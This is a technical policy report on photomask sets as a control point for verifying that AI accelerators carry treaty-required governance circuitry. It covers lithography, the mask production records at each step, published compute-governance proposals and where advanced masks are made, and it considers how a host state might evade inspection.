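# Photomask Sets as a Control Point for Verifying AI Chip Designs

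## What a photomask set is and why inspectors would look at it

A photomask, or reticle, is a square plate about fifteen centimetres on a side that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine, or scanner, passes light through the plate or reflects light off it, then projects a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, so each design needs dozens of masks, which together are called a mask set.

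Several researchers have suggested that states could agree on limits to AI development and build part of the enforcement into AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large models. States would then need a way to confirm that a factory in another country puts the required circuitry on its chips. Every chip from that factory gets its circuit pattern from a mask set, so the masks are a natural place to check, though the published proposals mostly focus on checks elsewhere.

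### Printing a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on silicon wafers 300 mm across from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding a dozen or more levels of metal wiring to connect them. The fab repeats much the same cycle for each layer. Machines cover the wafer with a film of the material for that layer and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer. The scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a developer fluid washes away the parts the light has altered. Etching then removes the film wherever no resist protects it. The fab strips the remaining resist, realigns the wafer to within a few nanometres, and starts on the next layer. A wafer can spend about three months in this cycle.

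In volume production, only the photomasks determine where wires run and which transistors they connect. Other steps control properties such as film thickness and edge steepness. Carelessness in those steps can ruin a chip with a good design, but it does not change the circuit's layout.

A scanner prints the same pattern repeatedly across a wafer, one rectangle at a time. Each rectangle, called the exposure field, measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and the mask holds the pattern at four times those dimensions, 104 by 132 mm. A chip printed in one piece can therefore be no larger than 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 square millimetres, 95 per cent of that limit. Designers make chips this large because more area fits more arithmetic units, and because moving data within one piece of silicon is faster and takes less energy than moving it between two. When one field is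 too small, they join several chips in a package, as Nvidia did with two near-maximum chips in its Blackwell generation.

The large size of AI accelerators makes their masks easier to inspect. An accelerator the size of an H100 leaves no room in the exposure field for another chip, so each mask corresponds to one layer of one chip. With smaller chips, a field can hold many copies or several unrelated designs, and someone has to work out what each part of the mask is for.

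According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online reference on chipmaking, a single mask exposes many thousands of wafers, and mask makers inspect and repair their masks because a defect reaches every chip. About sixty chips of that size fit on a wafer, so ten thousand wafers would give some 600,000 accelerators before the fab discards the faulty ones. A deliberate change to a mask would spread in the same way as a defect.

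### Why one layer can need several masks

The formula R = k₁λ/NA gives the limit on how closely a scanner can print lines. R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect), and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, so the smallest possible R is about 36 nm. A single exposure can therefore print lines that repeat every 72 nm at best, and closer to every 80 nm in practice, but the tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm.

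Fabs get round this by splitting a layer across several masks. In the simplest scheme, the fab prints and etches every other line with one mask, then prints the lines in between with another. Wiring that repeats every 30 nm would take three or four exposures this way. Alternatively, the fab prints coarse guide lines with a single mask, deposits a thin film on the sides of each guide, and removes the guide itself, leaving two fine lines in its place. Further masks then cut those lines to length.

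Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an aperture of 0.33 and a realistic k₁ of 0.3 to 0.4, R is 12 to 16 nm, so one EUV mask can replace three or four DUV masks. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Chinese fabs have therefore made their advanced chips with DUV light and repeated exposures. An inspector at such a fab would have to account for more masks per design than one at a fab with EUV.

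Chipmakers seldom publish mask counts and do not publish the price of a set, so the available figures are trade estimates, and they vary. For a 7 nm-class process that uses only DUV, the estimates cluster around eighty masks. The 5 nm class needs about as many, since a dozen or so EUV masks replace a larger group of DUV ones. The 3 nm class, with around twenty EUV layers or more, probably needs about the same number or somewhat more. The names of these classes are labels and no longer match any dimension on the chip. Cost estimates are roughly 10 million dollars for a 7 nm set, 15 to 20 million for 5 nm and 30 million or more for 3 nm. These numbers are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

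Spread over 600,000 chips, a mask set costing 10 to 30 million dollars adds roughly 17 to 50 dollars to each, a tiny fraction of an accelerator's selling price. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, plan for governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. Such a government could easily afford a second mask set, but it would have difficulty making and using the set without leaving traces.

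### Governance features, and a fab that someone else runs

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with AI and concludes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace to tell a permitted computation from a prohibited one. This has led to interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls on the AI chip itself. In this report, a governance feature is circuitry that an agreement requires on a chip.

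One proposed feature is secure boot, in which a chip checks a cryptographic signature on its start-up software and refuses to run anything unsigned. Another is a protected key that lets a chip prove its identity, and researchers have suggested using such keys to confirm roughly where a chip is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, among other options. Under this scheme, a chip can do a fixed amount of computation, then stops or slows sharply until an outside authority issues a new licence. Some of these features could run in firmware on existing chips, perhaps within a year, but Al Ramiah and colleagues consider firmware vulnerable to well-resourced tampering and expect hardware versions to take longer.

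According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), features like these can support verification only if the monitored party's chips have them, the features are unusually secure, and the party uses them in particular ways. Masks mainly show whether the circuitry is present. A review of the layout behind the masks might also reveal a weakness or a hidden bypass. Masks cannot show how an operator later configures the chip, and they cannot contain each chip's unique secret key, because a mask prints the same pattern on every chip.

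Not every design puts the feature on the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart favour early work on the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, one version of which is a small secure processor next to the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. They estimate that a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. An inspector would learn nothing about such a device from the accelerator's masks, but could ask to see the separate, simpler mask set for the device's own processor.

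A rival state that runs the fab could show inspectors a design with the required circuitry and get it approved. It would then control the design data, masks, scanners and paperwork until the chip was finished. It could print the approved design for the inspectors and a different one for itself, or swap two or three masks so that the licence check is present but does nothing.

Many firms design chips and pay an outside factory to make them, and they face a milder form of this worry. *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, a patent by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes a customer who may want assurance that the factory did not use the wrong mask by mistake and that nobody altered or replaced the right one. A treaty verifier lacks the customer's contract and option of going to another supplier, and must allow for a host that cheats with the resources of a government.

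Quick tests on finished chips would be a weak substitute for inspecting the factory. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), functional and basic electrical testing gives negligible assurance against a sophisticated modification that leaves the chip's normal inputs and outputs unchanged. A licence circuit with a secret off switch would be such a modification. X-ray tomography and delayering, in which a laboratory strips a chip one layer at a time, give strong evidence but cost too much and take too long to use on every chip. They also need a reference to compare against. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes the full procedure as a complete teardown, recovery of the patterns in the silicon, and a check of those patterns against design layouts "with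 verifiable provenance". A teardown therefore proves little if the only layout comes from the host and nobody can vouch for it.

Masks are easier to inspect than finished chips because perhaps eighty masks are used to make hundreds of thousands of chips, and inspecting a mask does not destroy it. A mask set that inspectors have already matched to a reviewed layout would also give them a trusted reference for chip teardowns.

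### What published proposals ask for at fabs

The earliest detailed scheme is in the appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Under its hypothetical agreement, states would guarantee that cutting-edge AI chips have certain design features, including a unique identifier, and would report the locations of the chips and the machines that make them. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and says it is not a policy recommendation. At fabs, inspectors would check declared numbers of chips and chip-making machines, measure output with instruments on the production line, monitor what enters and leaves the site, and search for undeclared machines.

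The fab list also includes "design information verification", a nuclear safeguards term for inspectors confirming that a plant's physical layout matches what the state declared. Baker would use it at a fab to find secret rooms. For the chips, he relies on sampling: inspectors choose identifiers at random, the operator produces those chips, and the inspectors look for tampering. Random sampling works well when violations are common. If one chip in ten lacked the feature, a random sample of thirty would include at least one such chip about 96 per cent of the time. But a sample of any size would miss chips that were never added to the declared stock.

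Baker's perimeter monitoring concentrates on AI chips, chip-making machines and construction items, so it doesn't cover a fifteen-centimetre mask in its carrying case unless someone adds masks to the list. He comes closest to mask inspection in a footnote, where he wonders whether inspectors could examine chip-making machines directly to verify that they build the desired features in from the start. He suspects that this would be technically harder, more disruptive and worse for secrecy than sampling finished chips. He may be right about the machines, but inspecting a scanner would also reveal little about the design, because it prints whatever mask the fab loads into it. The mask carries that information, and examining it need not involve opening up a scanner.

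*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes two uses of fab inspections. Inspectors could use floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on a fab's output, and they could check for EUV machines to learn what sort of chips it can make. The presence of an EUV machine is good evidence that a fab can produce advanced chips, but its absence does not rule this out, since 7 nm-class chips have been made with DUV light.

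In the same passage, inspectors would examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to check for the required mechanisms. This timing helps because a half-built chip's lower layers are still near the surface, where a microscope can reach them without a teardown. The passage does not mention masks. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capability as the likely way to defeat fab inspections. Their example does not cover a declared production line that runs an undeclared design.

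Scher and Thiergart of MIRI make the most extensive proposal for checking chip designs. They propose that international inspectors evaluate the designs for backdoors, then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement the intended design, with repeated tests while the chip is still in development. Because the designs are sensitive, they suggest using a small group of experts from each country under strict information security. They also want inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at fabs, and think these measures could start in under a year. All their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption.

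One of their two checks reviews the design at the start of production, and the other examines a handful of finished chips at the end. Neither the entry on design evaluation nor the entry on fab inspection deals with the masks in between, although matching the plates to the reviewed design would extend the review to every chip those plates print. A later MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), rates the technical readiness of various measures. Fab inspections, including checks that a fab manufactures only authorised chip designs, get "Medium", which means that real-world use would take significant effort. Verifying that new chips have their governance features to specification gets "Low", the grade for measures without even a working prototype. Part of the difficulty must be that the features do not yet exist in finished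 form, but part is comparing a physical object with a specification, which masks make easier.

Al Ramiah and colleagues include masks in their proposed "Pause Button", a system for halting AI training above a set amount of computation. Part of the system would track the inputs to chipmaking so that nobody can build a secret supply. The top tier of its three-tier register covers EUV scanners, chip-design software and inspection tools. The next tier, components and consumables, includes "EUV photomasks (reticles), blanks, and pellicles", alongside process gases, photoresists and quartz parts. (A blank is a mask that has no pattern yet, and a pellicle is the thin membrane that keeps dust off the pattern.) Suppliers would declare transfers, tag items with barcodes or radio-frequency labels, and submit to audits and site inspections.

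These measures treat the mask as a controlled good, like a rare gas. A tag records where a mask has been but nothing about the circuit on it, and none of the checks in that part of the proposal compares the pattern with an approved design. The register also leaves out DUV masks, although the proposal allows additions to the list. This is a serious omission for China, because under the list as written, a fab without EUV scanners could make advanced accelerators with DUV masks that nobody tracks.

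The newest of these proposals, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), comes from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and covers the whole production chain. It sets out the possible attacks from design through manufacturing, including mask making, and concludes that no single countermeasure protects well enough. It recommends layers of defence, with the most effort on the chips whose corruption would do most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verifying, using data-sharing methods that keep commercial secrets private. If the paper is right, a mask check should be judged as one layer among several, by the attacks it would catch that the others miss.

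### Which design the fab prints, and whether it prints anything else

An inspector with access to masks wants to know which design a given set prints and whether that design contains the governance feature. The inspector also wants to know whether the fab prints advanced chips from masks they have never seen.

An inspector can check whether a declared mask matches the reviewed design by imaging the plate and comparing it with the layout data. The comparison is demanding, but all the evidence is available. Examining the declared masks cannot show whether other plates exist. That requires evidence about totals, such as how many plates the mask shops produced and how many wafers the scanners exposed with each. Honest fabs complicate the count because they order duplicates of heavily used masks and replace some plates whenever they correct a design. A second copy of a plate is therefore normal,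 but the inspector has to check that it is really a copy.

Baker similarly divides his verification problem into chips at declared places that lack the required features and chips that are somewhere undeclared. The nuclear record he reviews suggests that the undeclared chips deserve more worry. He found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, but the same inspection system, which was built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors eventually investigated secret sites in four countries, and in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, they did so mainly or entirely because an intelligence agency had tipped them off.

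## How a mask is made and what records each step leaves

A mask begins as part of a layout file, which describes the geometric shapes in every layer of a chip, and ends as a glass plate in a fab's storage racks. Almost every step in between leaves a record. Mask shops, the factories that make masks, keep these records because faulty masks are expensive and engineers need to trace the source of each fault. An inspector could also use the records, but would need to ask who wrote each one and whether anyone else could disprove it.

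### From tape-out to the mask order

When designers finish a chip, they send the layout file to the fab that will print it, a step called tape-out. The file is usually in GDSII format or its more compact successor, OASIS. The designers also send a form that names the chip, the manufacturing process and the layers in the file. They normally include a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. The fab recomputes the checksum when the file arrives, and a different result means the file changed on the way.

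The fab then tests the layout against its design rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires, and makes changes of its own. Designers often work with outlines of ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays, and the fab replaces these outlines with the full blocks. The designers or the fab add dummy metal shapes to empty areas so that polishing leaves the wafer flat. The fab also places alignment marks and test structures in the strips between chips, computes some masks by combining several drawn layers, and splits the densest layers across several masks.

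The designers' file can therefore be incomplete, so a reviewer who approves it may not have seen every transistor. A host that wanted to weaken a licence check could do it while inserting the blocks, since the fab's software is already replacing parts of the layout then. The reviewer needs the merged file and the fab's log of its changes.

Next the fab orders the masks. The trade body SEMI's *Specification of Data Structures for Photomask Orders* sets a standard format for the customer's order and for the measurements and qualification data that the mask shop sends back. Files in this format would show an inspector what the fab asked for and what the shop claims to have delivered. But more than ten years after the first version came out, only a few chip suppliers were ordering this way, although all the major mask vendors supported it. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive, though still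 valid for use. Inspectors should therefore expect each firm to have its own order form, but they might use the SEMI format as a template for declarations.

### Why the mask does not match the layout

The finest shapes on a chip are close to the limit of what a scanner can resolve. Its lens collects only part of the light that a fine pattern scatters, so corners print round, lines end short, and a line in a crowded area prints at a different width from the same line standing alone. Fabs compensate by distorting the mask pattern in advance, which is called optical proximity correction (OPC).

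OPC software cuts the outline of each shape into short segments and simulates what the mask would print. It measures how far each simulated edge falls from its target, moves the segments to reduce the error, and repeats the simulation until the errors are within tolerance. The corrected shapes have small hammerheads at line ends and extra squares at corners. Isolated lines also get thin lines beside them, called sub-resolution assist features, which are too narrow to print but improve the image of the isolated line.

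A more radical method, inverse lithography, lets the software choose the whole mask pattern. In simplified form, the light reaching the wafer is

I = Σₖ wₖ |hₖ ⊗ M|²

where M is the mask pattern, each hₖ describes one way in which the optics blur it, wₖ is the weight of that contribution, and ⊗ stands for the blurring operation. The resist responds wherever I exceeds a threshold, which gives a printed pattern Z. The software searches for the M that minimises the difference between Z and the target T, usually with extra terms for small errors in focus and exposure. The blurring, the squaring and the threshold all discard information, so many different masks print nearly the same pattern. The same layout also gives a different mask whenever the fab updates its optical model.

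The target can change too. *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* (2024) describes an algorithm that first converts the design into a curved target. While optimising the mask, it also removes notches from the edges and thickens narrow parts so that the mask is easier to make. The paper leaves scaling to full chips for future work. In a panel discussion reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), Chan-Uk Jeon, a former head of a chipmaker's mask shop who is now at the mask maker Tekscend, said that such shops already use curved corrections at trouble spots but that he expects whole chips to take longer. In a 2025 poll by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam mask making, 77 per cent of respondents thought leading-edge shops could handle at least a limited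 number of curved masks in volume production by the end of 2026.

Splitting a layer across several masks makes the mismatch between the masks and the designer's file worse. A mask that prints only the guide lines for fine wiring may contain none of the wires in that file.

An inspector who compared a mask image with the designer's layout would thus find differences almost everywhere, even if the host were honest. A useful comparison requires the fab's data. The inspector can rerun the fab's OPC recipe on the reviewed layout and compare the result with the mask data, or simulate what the mask data would print and compare that with the layout. Both methods need the fab's optical and resist models, which it guards closely. But OPC is not supposed to change which shapes connect, so a missing transistor or a severed wire should still be visible in the simulated print.

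### Preparing the data and writing the plate

The mask shop converts the corrected pattern into the format its writing machine reads, a step called fracturing because older machines need the shapes broken into rectangles and trapezoids. It also adjusts for the way electrons scatter in the plate. A job file, or job deck, then specifies which pattern files the machine uses. SEMI's *Specification for Job Deck Data Format for Mask Tools*, last revised in 2021, defines a common format for job decks.

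The job file may be derived from the order, which would limit what comparing them can show. *Network-based photomask data entry interface and instruction generator for manufacturing photomasks*, a patent, describes a system in which the customer fills in order screens and the manufacturer's computers turn those entries into fracturing and machine instructions. With such a system, a mismatch would suggest that somebody intervened after the order, but the comparison would not catch a false order, because the job file would agree with it.

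Data preparation is slow and sometimes introduces errors. In a survey covering July 2016 to June 2017, mask makers reported that it took an average of more than 21 hours per mask for the 7 to 10 nm classes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017). They also named data-preparation errors as the leading cause of returned masks, at 28 per cent. A mask shop mostly checks a plate against the data that its machine received, so a plate with the wrong pattern can pass inspection if the file was wrong, whether by mistake or through deliberate alteration.

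The blank that goes into the writer carries a light-blocking film and an electron-sensitive resist. (An EUV blank has a mirror coating beneath its absorbing film.) The writer scans the plate with electrons in a vacuum. For most of the past two decades, advanced shops used variable-shaped-beam machines, which form one beam into a rectangle or similar shape and stamp the pattern one shot at a time. The writing time is roughly

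T ≈ N × (D/J + t)

where N is the number of shots, D is the dose (the electric charge the resist needs per unit area), J is the current density of the beam, and t is the time the beam takes to settle between shots. Every jog and hammerhead that OPC adds increases N, and a curve needs many thin slivers. By 2016 the most complex masks took well over 30 hours each.

A multi-beam writer splits the electron beam into about 260,000 beamlets, each 16 to 20 nm wide at the plate, and switches each one on or off separately. The plate moves beneath them while the machine fills in a grid of pixels, much as an inkjet printer does. When exposure is the slowest part of the process, the time is proportional to

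A × D / (m × b² × J)

where A is the area to write, m is the number of beamlets and b is the width of each. Nothing in this expression depends on the shapes. When loading the pixel data is the slowest part, the time is still nearly constant, because a blank area has as many pixels as a crowded one. At a 16 nm beam width, the full pattern area of a mask contains about fifty trillion beam-sized squares.

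Complex patterns still add time before writing, because curved shapes make very large files. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) reports that toolmakers and software firms are comparing ways to describe the curves, including Bezier curves, B-splines and chains of short straight lines. The same mask pattern saved in two formats has two different checksums, so a verifier would have to record the format along with the checksum.

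*2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) gives an average of 8.64 hours to write a mask on a variable-shaped-beam machine. A year later the averages were about 8 hours for those machines and 12 for multi-beam ones. The panel quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook* (2020) attributed the longer multi-beam average to shops giving those machines the hardest masks, some of which would take days on the older type. *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023) reports on a 2023 conference where a Samsung speaker put the writing time for EUV masks at 14 to 18 hours and the Austrian toolmaker IMS Nanofabrication counted 50 of its multi-beam machines in the field.

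*Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) describes a newer mask writer with 590,000 beams. The paper, by three employees of the manufacturer, IMS, claims that the machine cuts the writing time for 2 nm-class EUV masks more than tenfold compared with variable-shaped-beam machines.

The machine's log would normally list the plate, the job file, the dose, and the start and end times. On a multi-beam machine, a mask takes the same time to write with or without a licence check, so the times can't be used to identify the circuit. They do limit how many plates the machine can have written, which is at most 730 a year at 12 hours each. A set of eighty would occupy the machine for forty days if every mask needed it, though many would not, because shops write the coarser layers on cheaper tools. Three replacement masks would take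 a day and a half, which a host could more easily pass off as maintenance.

### From the writer to the fab

After writing the pattern, the shop develops the resist, etches the film beneath it, strips the remaining resist and cleans the plate. Technicians measure the widths of selected features with an electron microscope and use another tool to check that features are within a nanometre or two of their intended positions. An inspection machine then scans the whole pattern for defects, often by comparing it with the data used to write it.

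A repair tool can fix many defects by removing stray material or depositing a missing patch at a chosen point. Its log should give the coordinates and images from before and after the repair. In principle, someone could use the same tool to cut or bridge a wire on purpose, so an inspection done before the last repair has limited value.

For most DUV masks, the shop then glues on a frame carrying the pellicle and inspects the plate again through the pellicle. Chipmakers have been slower to fit pellicles to EUV masks because the membrane absorbs some of the light and slows production. Without a pellicle, an EUV mask needs more cleaning and wears out sooner. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the panel that Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2025, said that chipmakers need several copies of an EUV mask because they have to clean and requalify them. An honest EUV fab's records would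 therefore include a cleaning history for each copy.

The shop packs the finished mask in a clean carrier and ships it with a certificate of its measurements. The fab logs its arrival, usually inspects it again, and assigns it a place in the racks. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019) reports that masks in the 7 to 10 nm range took an average of 11 days from order to delivery. Two years earlier, the average was nearly 12 days.

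The overall mask yield, the share that come out usable, has held at about 94 per cent. For EUV masks it was 72 per cent in 2018, according to Semiconductor Digest (2018), then 74 per cent in 2019 and 91 per cent in 2020. At 94 per cent, a set of eighty masks uses about 85 blanks and leaves five rejects. Advanced masks probably fail more often than average, so the real number of rejects is likely to be higher. Each reject needs a scrap record, because a host could write off a good plate as a reject and keep it.

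The eleven companies in the 2019 survey reported 599,536 masks, of which 2,789, less than half a per cent, were for EUV. The ten in the 2020 survey reported 558,834 masks, but the respondents changed, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. Both figures leave out firms that did not answer, and EUV output has grown since. Most masks are for older and simpler chips, so an inspector could set aside the great majority if the shops reliably sorted their records by process.

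### The records side by side

The table follows one mask through the sequence. Firms differ in the names they use and in how much they keep.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What could expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | Layout file, checksum, tape-out form | Designer and fab | A copy of the file or checksum that the verifier took at the time |
| Edits by the fab | Merged layout, change log | Fab | A fresh comparison of the merged layout with the designer's file |
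| OPC | Recipe and model versions, corrected pattern, simulation report | Fab | A rerun of the recipe, or an independent simulation of the print |
| Order | Order form, with layer names and specifications | Fab and mask shop | The corrected pattern; the other party's copy, if the two are separate firms |
| Conversion | Job file, checksums of the pattern files | Mask shop | The corrected pattern, converted again |
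| Writing | Writer log, with plate number, job and times | Mask shop | Deliveries of blanks; the toolmaker's service records |
| Etching and measurement | Process log, measured widths and positions | Mask shop | New measurements of the plate |
| Inspection and repair | Defect map, repair log, images | Mask shop | A new inspection after the last repair |
| Pellicle | Fitting record | Mask shop | Deliveries of pellicles; the plate itself |
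| Shipment | Certificate, packing list | Mask shop, carrier and fab | The fab's arrival log; the plates in its racks |

### Which records an outsider could trust

The table is most useful when the records in its rows come from different firms. A merchant mask shop sells to other companies, which have their own files and their own reasons to complain. The *Order Support* page from Toppan, the mask maker now called Tekscend, describes an online system where customers can place orders, view their data and track masks through the company's factories. What customers see there comes from the shop's own database, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but they also have the orders they sent and the plates they received.

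In a captive shop, which a chipmaker owns for its own use, the same company writes both the order and the certificate. Tekscend says manufacturers keep their most advanced EUV masks in-house and outsource more conventional ones (Wang, 2026, *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*). The most advanced masks therefore have the least independent paperwork. Accounts are also little help. Jeon said captive shops do not approach pricing the way merchant shops do, so there may be no invoice at a market price to compare with the number of plates.

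A state that controls the designer, the fab and the mask shop could forge all ten rows consistently, but keeping up the forgery would take many people, and one of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart think that international regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a covert chip supply chain. Their judgement concerns a whole supply chain, though, and running a few extra plates through a declared shop would involve far fewer people, some of whom might not know which plates were undeclared.

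Records that begin outside the host's control are more useful. A foreign supplier of blanks or pellicles knows how many it shipped, and a later comparison of blanks with finished masks would depend on those numbers. A toolmaker's engineers may know how long a mask writer has run and which parts they have replaced. Their records provide only a coarse check, because the electron source in one maker's multi-beam machines lasts about a year and a few extra masks would not noticeably shorten its life. Both checks weaken if the host buys from domestic suppliers or if export controls stop foreign engineers from servicing the machines.

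Inspectors could also create their own records. In Baker's hypothetical scheme, highly centralised suppliers upstream of the fabs might have video cameras and continuous monitoring of what crosses the perimeter. Baker was thinking mainly of companies that make chip-making machines, but the same methods would suit a mask shop. Inspectors could use a camera at the door where blanks enter a mask-writing machine to count plates without seeing any of the patterns. They would have to own the camera and protect its data, because footage from the host's security system would be no more independent than the host's other records.

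For the files, a cryptographic hash is better than an ordinary checksum. Both are short numbers computed from a file, but an ordinary checksum mainly catches accidents. A skilled engineer can alter a file without changing its checksum, while doing so without changing a modern cryptographic hash is infeasible in practice. If inspectors compute the hash themselves when they review a design, the host can't later present a different file as the one they approved. The hash doesn't prove that the mask writer used that file, and signed logs of each edit would close only part of that gap.

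The plate is harder to falsify than any of the paperwork, because inspectors can measure it again with their own instruments. The host's logs help them decide which plates to ask for. An inspector might choose a past week at random, get the writer log for that week, and ask to see every plate it lists, including the rejects. This test would not catch a host that had left plates out of the log, but a host that had entered plates under false names would have to produce a plate to match each name.

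## Who makes masks for advanced chips

An inspector who wants to remeasure photomasks needs to know where they were made. The list of sites can be short, because few of the many companies that make photomasks can make them for an accelerator's critical layers. These are the transistor layers and the lowest levels of wiring, where the patterns are finest.

A mask set also contains many masks that are easier to make. *关于深圳市龙图光罩股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), the Shenzhen mask maker Longtu Photomask's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, explains that only a few critical layers need the company's finest process and that customers choose cheaper masks for the rest. Those cheaper masks can still matter to a verifier. The upper wiring layers carry power and some long signals, so a change to one of them might disconnect a licence check whose transistors are all in place.

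### Chipmakers' own shops

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, make most of their masks for processes below 28 nm in their own shops. Chips on the market are the clearest evidence of what these captive shops can do. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all released chips of roughly the 2 nm class, which need EUV masks. SMIC has made 7 nm-class processors for Huawei's phones since 2023 using only DUV scanners. The chips alone don't prove that the chipmakers' own shops made the masks, but this is the most likely explanation because chipmakers very rarely send out their hardest masks.

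Captive shops held 64 per cent of a 4 billion dollar mask market in 2018, according to SEMI's *renaissance in the photomask market*, which attributes their gains since 2000 to the rising cost of equipment for the most advanced masks. Photronics, an American merchant, says in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for the year to October 2025, that chipmakers once sold or closed their mask shops because they could not keep such costly equipment busy. It says some captive shops then invested faster than the merchants and won back most of the market by revenue, but that work has more recently been moving towards the merchants again.

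Tekscend gave a similar account in November 2026. Wang reports that memory chipmakers had long been reluctant to outsource mask work because they feared for their intellectual property. AI demand and a capacity shortage are now pushing more of the conventional work to merchants, while the EUV masks stay in-house. Both companies are merchants and have an interest in describing a growing market. Tekscend's account also focuses on memory, while foundries such as TSMC make the accelerators.

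If accelerator makers divide their work in the same way, a verifier would find outside records for only part of each mask set. Those records would still be useful because, according to Photronics, demand for masks depends mainly on how many designs its customers release, and much less on how many chips they sell. An order for thirty conventional masks is therefore a sign that a design exists, even if the chipmaker makes the EUV masks itself. A verifier could compare the orders merchants receive with the list of registered designs and ask about any order that matches none of them.

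This check would work less well in China. A Chinese fab without EUV scanners prints its critical layers with DUV masks, and SMIC makes the hardest of those itself. A merchant mask maker might then get orders for only the coarser layers, or no orders if the fab has enough capacity to write the whole set.

### Merchants and their plants in China

Photronics has eleven plants: three in Taiwan, three in the United States, two in China, two in Europe and one in South Korea. It counts chip masks for 28 nm and finer processes as "high-end", so its high-end sales are weak evidence that it could supply a 7 nm critical layer. The company says it can make full sets at 32 nm and above and at "various high-end nodes", which it does not list.

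Photronics lists its work on masks for 7 nm and below, including EUV, under research and development. It spent 15.8 million dollars on all research that year, about the price of one 5 nm-class mask set. Photronics' *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports 2.6 million dollars of research spending in the quarter to 1 February 2026, down from 4.3 million a year earlier. Photronics (2025) said in a results announcement that it expected new capabilities in South Korea to bring in more leading-edge designs "in the future". It has already installed a multi-beam writer and expects to spend about 330 million dollars on plant and equipment in its 2026 financial year. Photronics may well become a supplier of the finest masks, but its filings do not show that it is one yet.

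Photronics has two plants in China. One, in Xiamen, is a joint venture with Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) of Japan, and the other, in Hefei, makes masks for display screens. Photronics lists DNP among its competitors everywhere except Taiwan and China, where the two are partners. The Xiamen plant might be easier to check than a wholly Chinese-owned one because its parent companies are abroad and may hold copies of its records. Chinese law could stop the parents from handing over those records, so an agreement would have to authorise the transfer.

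Photronics, a merchant mask maker, typically ships a mask between one day and three weeks after the order, and customers sometimes want the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the design data. An inspector who visited once a quarter would miss most jobs, so order records and cameras would have to cover the time between visits. Photronics had about 636 customers in 2025, but five of them provided half its revenue, and only the few that make advanced logic chips would matter to inspectors.

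The *Corporate Overview* of Tekscend Photomask, a Japanese merchant mask maker, lists bases in the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, China and Singapore. A quality certificate from LRQA, a British certification firm, places Tekscend's Shanghai company at 800 Yishan Road. An investor article, *¥156.6 Billion! The Second Largest IPO in the Masking World is Here*, says the group makes masks from 90 nm down to 1 nm, including EUV masks. No company mass-produces chips at 1 nm, so that figure can only describe development work. Tekscend says it develops EUV masks jointly with leading chip companies. These sources don't show what the Shanghai site can make, so an inspector would have to examine its mask writers and inspection machines to find out.

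DNP has announced EUV mask processes for the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. Such an announcement usually means the company has made test plates to specification, which is weaker evidence of capability than a chipmaker using the masks in volume production.

### China's own mask makers

According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei are expanding or preparing to start production at 7 nm or even 5 nm. Nikkei's unnamed sources put current output at under 20,000 wafers and the target at 100,000 within one to two years, presumably per month. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips are already in phones that anyone can buy and take apart, but the 5 nm production is a plan reported second-hand.

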